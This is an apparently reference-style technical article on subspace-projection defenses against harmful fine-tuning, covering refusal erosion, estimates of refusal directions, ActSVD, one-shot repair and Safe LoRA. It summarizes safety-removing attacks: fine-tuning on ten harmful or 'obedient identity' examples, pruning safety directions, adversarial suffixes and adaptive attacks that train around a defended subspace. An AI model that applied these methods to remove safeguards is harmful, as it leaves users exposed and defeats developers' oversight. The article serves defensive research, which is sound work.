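# Subspace-projection defenses against harmful fine-tuning, and whether safety in language models is low-dimensional

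## How fine-tuning erodes refusal, and what a small safety subspace would mean

A subspace-projection defense tries to keep a language model safe during further training. The defender estimates a small set of directions, in the model's weights or internal activations, that seem to carry its safe behavior, then controls how training can move the model along them. The method assumes that safety depends on few directions compared with the model's billions of parameters, and that a defender can find them.

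To build a chat model, developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text. The base model continues text but does not consistently refuse requests. Alignment training turns it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. To teach refusal, developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes, and they commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Models also learn to associate harmless wording in the harmful queries with refusal, so they refuse some innocent requests too.

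### What a few examples remove

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt it to a task. It changes the same weights that alignment training set, and nothing in the procedure protects the model's refusals. The standard demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023, presented at ICLR 2024). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on several small or ordinary datasets and tested each model on 330 harmful requests. The table gives the share that drew a fully compliant answer before and after fine-tuning.

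| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient identity" examples (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. The "identity" examples train the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to open its answers with an affirmation, but they contain nothing toxic.

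Fine-tuning also erodes refusal in newer models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six open models from four families on 100 harmful examples, and refusal rates fell from 0.91–1.00 to 0.00–0.06. Five examples were enough to bring refusal below 0.20 on Llama-3.1-8B, but ten were too few on two of the other models.

Further experiments also support the harmless-data result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly after removing all safety-related questions, and harmfulness rose in every case. When they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the damage was far smaller, which suggests that it comes from the new content or format of the data rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. *Safety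 Offset Learning* (2026) pairs harmless answers with benign prompts that the aligned model at first refuses, and asks when the learned compliance spreads to harmful requests.

### Who the defender faces

The easiest case to defend against is accidental contamination, because nobody is trying to defeat the defense. A customer's dataset contains a few harmful pairs, or only harmless data that happens to erode refusal.

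A hostile customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the data deliberately, but the provider still runs the training and can constrain the update, or project it afterwards, before anyone uses the model. Screening the data is not enough. OpenAI's own moderation flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, and the identity examples passed every filter they tried. Mixing in 100 safety examples cut the share of fully compliant responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%. These failures are a reason to work on the update itself, and they explain why Stanford HAI (2024), in a policy brief on the same experiments, judged that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones.

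Someone who holds open weights controls the data, the training procedure and whether to run any defense, so they can skip the projection, which then protects nobody. The projection becomes useful again if they publish the result as an adapter (a small file that holds only the update) and a cautious user wants to clean it before installing it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats adapter distribution as a separate type of attacker access, alongside access to the data, the weights and a fine-tuning interface.

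A defense can work when harmful data gets into a fine-tuning set by accident but fail against a hostile customer, who can choose to include more of it. When Lee and colleagues froze the lower 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers during fine-tuning, refusal held at 0.74 to 0.92 with 5% harmful data but fell to between 0.08 and 0.14 with 15%.

### Updates, subspaces and projections

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each matrix $W$ takes a vector $x$, a list of numbers that represents the text at some point inside the model, and returns $Wx$. Fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta W$ to $W$, so the new matrix is $W + \Delta W$.

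Full fine-tuning trains every entry of $\Delta W$. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes $W$ and trains $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. This update has rank at most $r$, so its output for any input is a combination of the same $r$ directions. Lee and colleagues used $r = 16$, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

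Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into simple pieces, in order of size:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 r_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 r_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $r_i$, produces one output direction $u_i$, and has a strength $\sigma_i$. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $r_i$. Defenders often apply the decomposition to the alignment matrix $V$, the aligned weights minus the base weights, and keep the $k$ strongest pieces.

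A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen vectors. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, and a vector is orthogonal to a subspace if it is orthogonal to every vector in it. If the columns of a matrix $U_k$ are $k$ mutually orthogonal vectors of length one, the projection $P = U_k U_k^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace they form and removes the rest. The matrix $I - P$ removes the part in the subspace and keeps the rest, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

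An update is a matrix, so a defender can project it on either side. $P\,\Delta W$ limits what the update can produce; $\Delta W\,P$ limits which inputs it responds to. A two-by-two case shows how much this matters. Take

$$V=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The strongest piece of $V$ has the direction $(1,0)$ on both its input and its output side, so with $k=1$ the projection is the same matrix for both:

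$$P=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad P\,\Delta W=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Delta W\,P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The two results have no nonzero entry in common. For the input $(1,1)$, the full update adds $(2,1)$ to the output, the output-side projection leaves $(2,0)$, and the input-side projection leaves $(0,1)$. If size means the sum of squared entries, which is 5 for $\Delta W$, the output-side projection keeps 80% of the update and the input-side projection keeps 20%. In a real model the two sides usually have different directions, and if the matrix is not square they also have different dimensions. So "projects the update onto the safety subspace" is an incomplete description of a method unless the side is specified.

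Papers are not always clear about whether a projection acts on the input or output side. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that they select the right (input) singular vectors, but their formula multiplies from the left by $U_kU_k^\top$, which uses the left singular vectors and therefore projects on the output side.

Defenders also disagree about which part of an update to keep. Safe LoRA, an early method of this kind, projects a finished update onto the alignment subspace and keeps what lies inside. Other methods keep only what lies outside, because their designers reason that an update orthogonal to the safety directions cannot disturb them. Keeping the inside part can preserve damage, because projection ignores sign. For example, the update $-V$ would undo alignment training completely, and projecting it onto the strongest direction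 of $V$ keeps the largest part of that damage, the entry $-3$.

Some defenders look for the subspace in activations (the vectors $x$) instead of weights. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) splits each activation into $Px$ and $(I-P)x$ in this way, with $P$ built from directions that mediate refusal, and penalizes changes to $Px$ during training. Constraining weight updates can also limit changes along these directions. If a matrix adds its output to the model's running activations, removing the refusal directions from the output side of its update prevents the update from adding anything along them directly, though later layers can still respond to whatever else it adds.

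### Scoring refusal

Every result in this field depends on how researchers decide whether an answer counts as a refusal. The simpler of two common methods searches the answer for stock phrases. The other uses a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the answer and returns a verdict. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which traced refusal to one direction in a model's activations, uses both. It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and it scores harmful content separately with a judge model. Refusal rate and attack success rate are the shares of answers that receive the relevant verdict.

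Many judges grade on a scale. In the rubric of Qi and colleagues, GPT-4 gives a 1 if the model declines or steers the conversation away and a 5 if it fulfills the request without reservation. Ponkshe and colleagues report the average of such grades, which doesn't show how often the model complies fully. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 had a mean grade of 3.58, but half of its answers got a 5.

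Phrase matching and judges disagree often enough to change conclusions. After Alpaca training, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44.6% of the harmful requests without a refusal phrase, while the judge gave the top grade to 31.8%. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers both ways and found 9,653 disagreements. In 92% of these, the answer matched no refusal phrase but the judge, Llama-Guard-3, rated it safe. A typical example restates the request and adds that it is illegal and unethical, which doesn't help an attacker. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also found that a phrase detector missed most unsafe answers and most soft refusals.

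The reliability of the judges is less clear. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama-Guard-3-8B with human raters on 97 answers and found 94.8% agreement; all five errors overstated the attack's success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used more than 6,000 human labels and found that four judges, including Llama Guard 3, did barely better than chance on answers to jailbreak prompts. Sampling probably explains much of the gap, because people in the second audit labeled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. That audit also covers prompt attacks on intact models, whose output can be garbled in ways that a fine-tuned model's output usually is not. Applying its near-chance figure to fine-tuning experiments would therefore be a mistake. Comparing attack success rates across papers would also be a mistake,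 because *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found that two popular judges differed substantially over 5.27 million answers, by amounts that varied with the model and the attack.

Training noise also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run with different random seeds and got harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. A five-point gain in a single run is therefore very weak evidence that a defense works.

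Refusal scores measure only part of safety. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that recognizing harm and declining to help are separate steps inside the model. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction produced refusals without changing that judgment. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on the intact model's activations could still rank harmful prompts above benign ones in models that refused nothing after their attacks. Base models that never had alignment training separate the two kinds of prompt almost as well, so most of the knowledge that survives the attacks comes from pretraining.

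Refusal can also be the wrong response. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who disclose suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for help with self-harm, and refusing to engage with them is not safe. Most work on "safety subspaces" leaves such cases aside. Nearly all of it measures explicit refusal in open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, so "safety subspace" usually means "refusal subspace" in models of that size.

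### Five claims in one

The claim that "safety occupies a small subspace" contains at least five hypotheses, which can be true or false separately. The division is original to this reference.

- *Concentration*: a change in few directions is enough to remove or restore safety.
- *Recoverability*: a defender can estimate those directions from the weights or data at hand.
- *Specificity*: those directions carry safety and little that ordinary tasks need.
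- *Exclusivity*: every update that destroys safety must pass through those directions.
- *Stability*: those directions stay in place as fine-tuning proceeds.

If concentration holds, a projection that acts on a handful of directions per matrix should restore most of the lost refusal, and acting on more should add little. LoRA attacks already provide much of the evidence that changing a few directions can remove refusal. A rank-16 update takes refusal to zero on Llama-3.1-8B, so 16 directions per matrix are enough, though that totals 2,048 directions across four matrices in each of 32 layers. But a second attack may use a different 16 directions in each matrix.

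If recoverability holds, projection with the estimated subspace should beat a random-subspace control, which projects with a random subspace of the same dimension. It should also beat a scale-matched control, which shrinks the update by the same factor as the projection but keeps its direction. This second control is needed because projection nearly always makes an update smaller, and a smaller harmful update may do less harm whatever its direction. In the two-by-two example, the input-side projection cuts the length of the update from $\sqrt5$ to 1, so the scale-matched control is $\Delta W$ multiplied by 0.45. If the model refuses just as well with the shrunken update as with the projected one, the comparison gives no evidence that the subspace helped.

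Performance on ordinary tasks helps test whether the subspace is specific to safety. If it is, projection should remove the effect of a harmful update but keep nearly all the accuracy gained by fine-tuning on a task such as mathematics. If projection reduces accuracy and harmfulness at the same rate, the directions matter to the model but are not specific to safety.

Exclusivity is by far the strongest of the five because it covers every possible update, including those nobody has tried. A defense that relies on it should hold against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the subspace and trains around it. No number of successes against ordinary harmful data can establish exclusivity, because a single successful attack that avoids the subspace would refute it.

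If the safety subspace is stable, one computed before training should protect as well on the last step as on the first, and re-estimating it at the end should give largely the same subspace. A result from Asif and Amiri casts doubt on this. They re-estimated the refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B while fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, and the directions moved steadily away from their original position. However, that run used no defense, and constraining the updates might have kept the directions from moving.

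Suppose a provider removes ten estimated directions from every update, and a customer still ends up with a model that answers harmful requests. The provider can't tell from this failure alone which claim is false. If ten directions computed with hindsight from the harmful update would have restored refusal, recoverability fails for that estimator, but concentration survives. If re-estimating the directions during training would have preserved refusal, stability fails. If the customer deliberately trained outside the ten directions, only exclusivity is refuted, and the same projection may still work against accidental contamination. Concentration comes into question only if no small set of directions works, even with hindsight. A failure of specificity would not show up in the refusal rate, since the model might refuse everything it should but have become worse at its intended task.

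Which claims the defense needs depends on the threat model. Against accidental contamination, a provider can do without exclusivity because nobody is looking for a way around the subspace. Specificity matters a great deal, though, because most customers are honest and are paying for the model to learn their task. Against a hostile customer, the provider also needs exclusivity, or at least needs workarounds to take so much effort that few customers will use them. The defense does nothing against someone who holds the open weights, even if all five claims are true, because they can skip the projection.

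## Estimating a safety subspace and its size

Before projecting an update, a defender has to estimate the safety subspace. Estimates come from three sources: the difference in weights between two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), activations on harmful prompts, and gradients of a loss that is low when the model refuses. Each source gives one or more directions for every layer or weight matrix, usually in order of size. There is no natural cutoff, so the defender has to choose how many directions to keep, and the claim that safety is low-dimensional partly depends on that choice.

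### Weight differences

The easiest way to estimate the subspace is from the alignment matrix $V$, which requires the base and aligned weights but no prompts. A defender can keep the $k$ strongest directions of $V$. To avoid choosing $k$, they can instead keep every direction and weight each by its squared strength, as Lee and colleagues do in one of their projections. A direction's strength reflects how much alignment training changed the weights, not how much the change matters for safety. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so a strong direction in $V$ may have little to do with refusal.

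A defender who has the damaged model can instead estimate where the damage is by decomposing the harmful update. Each layer of the models in these experiments has four large weight matrices in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three in the MLP part, which processes each position separately. Lee and colleagues attacked four models with short runs that changed only the attention matrices, then removed the two largest components of each matrix's update. Refusal returned to between 0.76 and 1.00, while removing two random directions never brought it above 0.26. The damage was therefore concentrated, but it is less clear that the specific directions mattered, because the top two components held about 69% of the update's squared size on Llama-3.1-8B and the random removals were not matched for size.

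The sizes of the pieces also did not show how many to remove. In nine runs on Llama-3.1-8B that mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, Lee and colleagues looked for the smallest number of pieces whose removal restored at least 80% of the original refusal rate. Two runs required removing one piece, six required two, and one required four. The top two pieces held 65% to 67% of the total squared size in all nine runs, including the one that required removing four.

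### Directions in activations

To find a refusal direction, researchers usually subtract one average activation from another. In the version that *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses, $R$ is a set of prompts the model refuses, $N$ is a set it answers, and $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer:

$$r=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x).$$

If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, then $h-(\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$ is the activation with that direction removed. The researcher also has to choose which token's activation to read, in this case the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of prompts matters too, because contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, instead of refused and answered ones, mixes in the recognition of harm, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated from refusal.

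The difference between two averages is a single vector, so this method would return one direction even if refusal used fifty. The evidence for a single direction comes from interventions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal of harmful requests by removing the direction and induced refusal of harmless ones by adding it. One direction was enough to change the behavior both ways, but the result doesn't rule out other directions that would also work.

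Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later used gradients to search for directions that control refusal and found whole cones of them, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. A cone is the set of all sums of a few vectors with non-negative weights, and any direction inside these cones could mediate refusal. Two research groups could therefore estimate different directions from different prompts, and both directions could pass the intervention test.

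The estimated number of dimensions can also depend on whether researchers add a direction or remove it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks a capability. The directions differ, though those for safety and content policy are closer to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing innocent ones, which makes refusal look one-dimensional. But when researchers remove directions, several refusal components remain.

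Researchers who want a larger activation subspace need another rule for its size. *EmoRSS* (2026) starts from one refusal direction and a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It builds the subspace from the $K$ dictionary directions closest to the refusal direction, with $K$ chosen by hand. Another common rule keeps enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variation among activations. Using a share of 80%, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that refusals of innocent requests need substantially more directions than refusals of harmful ones. But activations also vary with the topic and wording of a prompt, so this rule can include directions that have no effect on whether the model refuses.

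### ActSVD: from activations to weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, combined activations with weights in a method called ActSVD. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. These models are now old, but the study is still the clearest early measurement of how little an experimenter has to remove to compromise safety. ActSVD has four steps.

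1. Prompt the 7B model with 420 harmful instructions, keep the answers that decline, and sample 128 prompt-and-answer pairs.
2. For a weight matrix $W$, record the activations that enter it at each token of the answers, and stack them as the columns of a matrix $X$.
3. Decompose the outputs $WX$ and keep the $r$ strongest output directions as the columns of $U$.
4. Replace $W$ with $\widehat W=UU^\top W$, an output-side projection of the original matrix.

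Among all matrices of rank at most $r$, this $\widehat W$ changes the recorded outputs least, as measured by the sum of squared differences. Any matrix of rank at most $r$ produces outputs of rank at most $r$, and by the Eckart–Young theorem, $UU^\top WX$ is the closest matrix of that rank to $WX$. Setting $\widehat W=UU^\top W$ gives that output. Wei and colleagues work through the model in order and recompute the activations after each layer, so later estimates account for earlier edits.

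This method finds the directions that matter most when the model writes refusals, but many of those directions also matter for writing other text. When Wei and colleagues removed only the strongest safety direction from each matrix, mean accuracy on six reasoning and comprehension tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.38.

They therefore added a second calculation to protect utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. They ran ActSVD again on ordinary instructions and answers, which gives a projection $\Pi_u$ onto the strongest utility directions alongside the projection $\Pi_s$ onto the strongest safety directions. The part they remove is

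$$E=(I-\Pi_u)\,\Pi_s W,\qquad \widetilde W=W-E.$$

$\Pi_s$ acts first, selecting the part of the matrix's output in the safety subspace, and then $I-\Pi_u$ removes that part's component in the utility subspace. Since $\Pi_u(I-\Pi_u)=0$, we have $\Pi_u\widetilde W=\Pi_u W$, so the edit does not change the output's component in the utility subspace.

This method limits side effects but doesn't eliminate them, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the safety direction be $(0.6,0.8)$ and the utility direction $(1,0)$. If the matrix would have produced the pure safety output $(0.6,0.8)$, the edited matrix produces $(0.6,0)$, keeping only the part shared with the utility direction. If it would have produced the pure utility output $(1,0)$, the edited matrix produces $(1,-0.48)$. The utility part is intact, but the edit has added a component outside the utility direction because the two directions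 are not at right angles.

Wei and colleagues chose the two dimensions by searching a grid for settings that damaged safety while preserving accuracy. The table gives four of the best settings. The rank of the edit to each matrix is at most the number of safety directions.

| Model | Safety directions | Utility directions protected | Attack success, ordinary prompts | Attack success, adversarial suffix | Mean task accuracy |
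|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6 of 4,096 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 96 of 4,096 | 646 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 120 of 5,120 | 1,370 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 120 of 5,120 | 720 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Removing at most six directions per matrix made the 7B model answer most harmful requests without lowering its accuracy. The 13B result is weaker. On ordinary prompts, attack success stayed between 0.30 and 0.41 in the settings that kept accuracy at 0.60 or more, and it reached 0.91 only when accuracy dropped to 0.52. The 13B model fails almost completely only when the prompt also includes an adversarial suffix, a string optimized by an attacker to make models comply.

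These attack success rates come from phrase matching, which counts a soft refusal or a garbled answer as a successful attack. The task scores make widespread gibberish unlikely, but they measure short answers to fixed questions and would miss some loss of fluency. Reporting the best settings from a search also makes the numbers somewhat optimistic. These problems probably don't overturn the 7B result, because the gap between 6 and 4,096 is so large.

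How large the safety region appears depends on what is removed. Wei and colleagues also removed individual weights that scored high for safety but not for utility. On the 7B model, they had to remove 2% to 3% of all weights to reach attack success of 0.70 to 0.92, and task accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.53. They also tested whether they could locate the safety region by finding the parts of the model that recognize harm. About half of the model's 1,024 attention heads (units within the attention layers) could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. However, removing the best of these heads damaged safety less than removing the selected weights did at the same task accuracy.

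### The gradient of one refusal

Estimating the subspace from a gradient can require even less data, as little as one harmful request paired with a refusal. The gradient measures how the loss would change with each weight, and a training step corrects the model by moving the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient for one weight matrix has the same shape as that matrix, so a defender can decompose it as they would $V$ and rank the pieces by their share of the correction. SPF, a later defense that constrains updates during training, also uses the gradient of a single sample.

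Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report two repairs based on a single example. In the first, they took models damaged by training on 100 harmful examples and applied ordinary fine-tuning, with ten passes over one refusal to a question about bypassing security checks. The table gives attack success on 330 harmful requests, scored by a judge model.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
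|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Repairing models that had learned a task such as mathematics or database queries lowered their task scores by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked when the attacker had trained the model to give a harmful answer to the same security question. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, attack success fell from 96.4% to 0.0%, though the repair used ten examples because the fine-tuning interface requires at least ten.

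The choice of example affects attack success. Zhang and colleagues selected theirs from 256 candidates by optimizing for a model that stays close to the original on harmful prompts and to the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones. On Llama-2-7B, broadly worded refusals reduced attack success from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

Ten passes of unrestricted training can change the weights in many directions, so this repair shows that little data is enough, not that a small subspace is enough. The second repair tests the subspace directly. Zhang and colleagues decompose the gradient of the refusal example, keep its $k$ strongest pieces, and add

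$$-\alpha\,\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i r_i^\top$$

to the damaged weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. They conclude that 20 directions are enough to restore the original level of safety, although their appendix gives 50 as the number at which refusal nearly matches the original rate. The strength needs tuning as well. Attack success drops sharply once $\alpha$ passes 0.8, but above 1.2 the model starts to refuse harmless requests and its task performance falls quickly.

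Another argument for a small subspace is that the safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions. Its top 20 directions hold 86% of its squared size on Llama-2-7B, 92% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 94% to 95% on Mistral and Qwen. These shares are weaker evidence than they look, because any short text produces a low-rank gradient. For a matrix that receives input $x_t$ at token $t$, the gradient is $\sum_t\delta_t x_t^\top$, where $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. This limit applies to a cooking question with a short answer as much as to a request and refusal that together run to a few dozen tokens. With so few tokens, the top 100 directions should hold everything, but the reported share is 95% to 98%, so the gradients may come from longer text or several examples. Zhang and colleagues write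 that safety gradients have the highest concentration, but their table includes no other kind of gradient.

Their comparison between examples is more informative. They measured how much the gradient directions of one refusal overlap with those of the whole candidate set, and found values between 0.75 and 0.94. A value of 0 means the two subspaces are orthogonal, and 1 means the smaller lies inside the larger. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.005, so if the subspaces were that small, training on different refusals changes the weights in similar directions. But the overlap expected by chance rises with dimension, and reaches 0.5 if one subspace has 2,048 dimensions. The gradients for harmless questions with short, polite answers might also share many of these directions.

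Zhang and colleagues report no random-subspace control for the second repair. A correction of the same size built from a harmless example would be an even better control, because it would separate the effect of the refusal's content from the general effect of training on a short answer. They also report no benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the first repair, all three models in the table answered fewer harmful requests than before the attack, so they may have become more inclined to refuse in general. Scores on mathematics and database queries wouldn't reveal this.

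They also prove that the number of training steps the repair needs depends on a dimension $r$ rather than the number of parameters. The proof assumes the curvature of the loss is concentrated in about $r$ directions, so it shows what would follow from low dimensionality but isn't evidence for it.

### Transplanting one direction

Lee and colleagues compared a single direction with everything else that separates a damaged model from the original. They ran both models in step on the same harmful prompts, replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, and let the damaged model continue. Replacing the full activations restored refusal to between 0.85 and 1.00.

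They then collected the differences between the original and damaged activations in a matrix $D$ and found its strongest direction $u_1$. One version of the test added back only the part of the differences along that direction, $u_1u_1^\top D$, and another added back only the remainder, $D-u_1u_1^\top D$. If refusal depends on one direction, the first version should work about as well as the full transplant and the second should fail.

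| Model and attack | Layer | Full transplant | One direction | Remainder | One direction ÷ full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 17 of 40 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 22 of 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven matrices, 5 epochs | 18 of 32 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven matrices, 5 epochs | 26 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
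| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only, 3 epochs | 22 of 32 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only, 3 epochs | 26 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

OLMo-2-13B behaves as the single-direction account predicts, but Llama-3.1-8B does not. After the attention-only attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction alone recovers nothing and the remainder alone recovers at most 0.10, so restoring refusal requires both. After the longer attack, the remainder alone recovers 0.68 at layer 26, so the strongest direction is not necessary for most of the refusal. Restoring refusal in Yi-1.5-9B also requires both parts.

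The evidence comes from only four training runs and 40 prompts per condition, so one prompt moves a score by 0.025. The strongest direction in $D$ is the one along which the activations differ most, but another direction might contribute more to refusal. Lee and colleagues partly address this by writing the original model's refusal direction back into the damaged model. On Llama-3.1-8B, their best setting brought refusal to only 0.37, compared with 0.92 in the original model. The same repair on a Qwen model reached 0.98, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. The test also compares one direction with all the others together. It gives good reason to think that Llama-3.1-8B needs more than one direction, but it doesn't show how many.

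### How many directions are enough

Part of the disagreement about size comes from counting different things. Lee and colleagues remove two pieces per matrix from an attention-only update, which comes to 256 across Llama-3.1-8B's 128 attention matrices. Six directions in each of Llama-2-7B's 224 matrices come to 1,344, and 20 in each would come to 4,480. These totals are all greater than one, but they are small fractions of the directions available, since each matrix in either model has 4,096. Small changes to 128 matrices can also add up to a change in the activations that has many dimensions, which explains why Llama-3.1-8B can recover from an attention-only attack when a defender removes two pieces per matrix, yet recover nothing from one direction in its activations.

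The evidence therefore gives good support to a modest form of the concentration claim. In several models, a low-rank change to each matrix is enough to remove or restore refusal. The rank varies with the model, the attack and the method, and the support is weaker for Llama-2-13B, where removing refusal on ordinary prompts reduced accuracy. The stronger claim, that a single direction accounts for the whole effect, holds for OLMo-2-13B in the transplant test but not for Llama-3.1-8B or Yi-1.5-9B.

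Even a one-dimensional result would not show that a model's safety depends on only one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two signals along orthogonal directions exceeds 1, and a harmful prompt produces 0.7 on each. Deleting the first signal leaves 0.7 and stops the refusal. Doubling the second then brings the sum to 1.4 and restores it. The model uses both directions, even though each change involves only one. A defender who protected only the first signal would leave an attacker free to delete the second. Something similar may happen in real models, since when Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as critical for safety, fine-tuning on 50 or more ordinary examples still removed most refusals.

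## Projecting a finished update onto the alignment subspace

A provider who receives a finished adapter may not know which training examples were harmful, or whether any were. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed repairing the update using only the base and aligned weights, without safety data or further training. Most later weight projections borrow from this method, but its two formulas do quite different things, and neither reliably projects onto a small subspace.

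### The procedure

Safe LoRA treats each weight matrix separately, in four steps.

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get the alignment matrix $V$.
2. Build an operator from $V$, a square matrix that acts on the output side of the update.
3. Multiply the update by the operator, and compute the cosine similarity between the result and the original update. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are orthogonal.
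4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, replace the update with the multiplied version. Otherwise leave it alone. A defender can also fix a number $K$ and replace the $K$ updates with the lowest similarity.

Hsu and colleagues assume that an update with low similarity has moved away from alignment, and that this causes the loss of safety. They leave the other updates unchanged to preserve what the model learned about its task.

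They give two operators for the second step:

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,\qquad C=\frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}.$$

The first is the standard formula for projecting onto the space of all outputs that $V$ can produce. In the second, $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. Hsu and colleagues introduce $C$ as a faster approximation, which takes 0.0086 seconds per matrix instead of 2.17. Their main experiments apply LoRA to only 64 matrices (two in each of 32 layers), so the approximation saves a little over two minutes in total.

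The method needs an unaligned model to subtract from the aligned one. Hsu and colleagues tried both the official base model and a chat model whose safety they had removed by harmful fine-tuning, and the two gave nearly the same harmfulness scores. They use the base model by default, but if a developer publishes only the chat version, a defender could make an unaligned copy by fine-tuning it on harmful data.

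### The original results

The table gives attack success, measured by checking responses for refusal phrases, and a task score. For the purely harmful data and Alpaca, the task score is MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality on a scale of 1 to 10. For the mixed data, which combines 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples, the score is the word overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries.

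| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success: original → LoRA → Safe LoRA | Task score: LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 3.03% → 95.76% → 3.03% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 7.27% → 94.85% → 6.36% | 5.85 → 5.05 |
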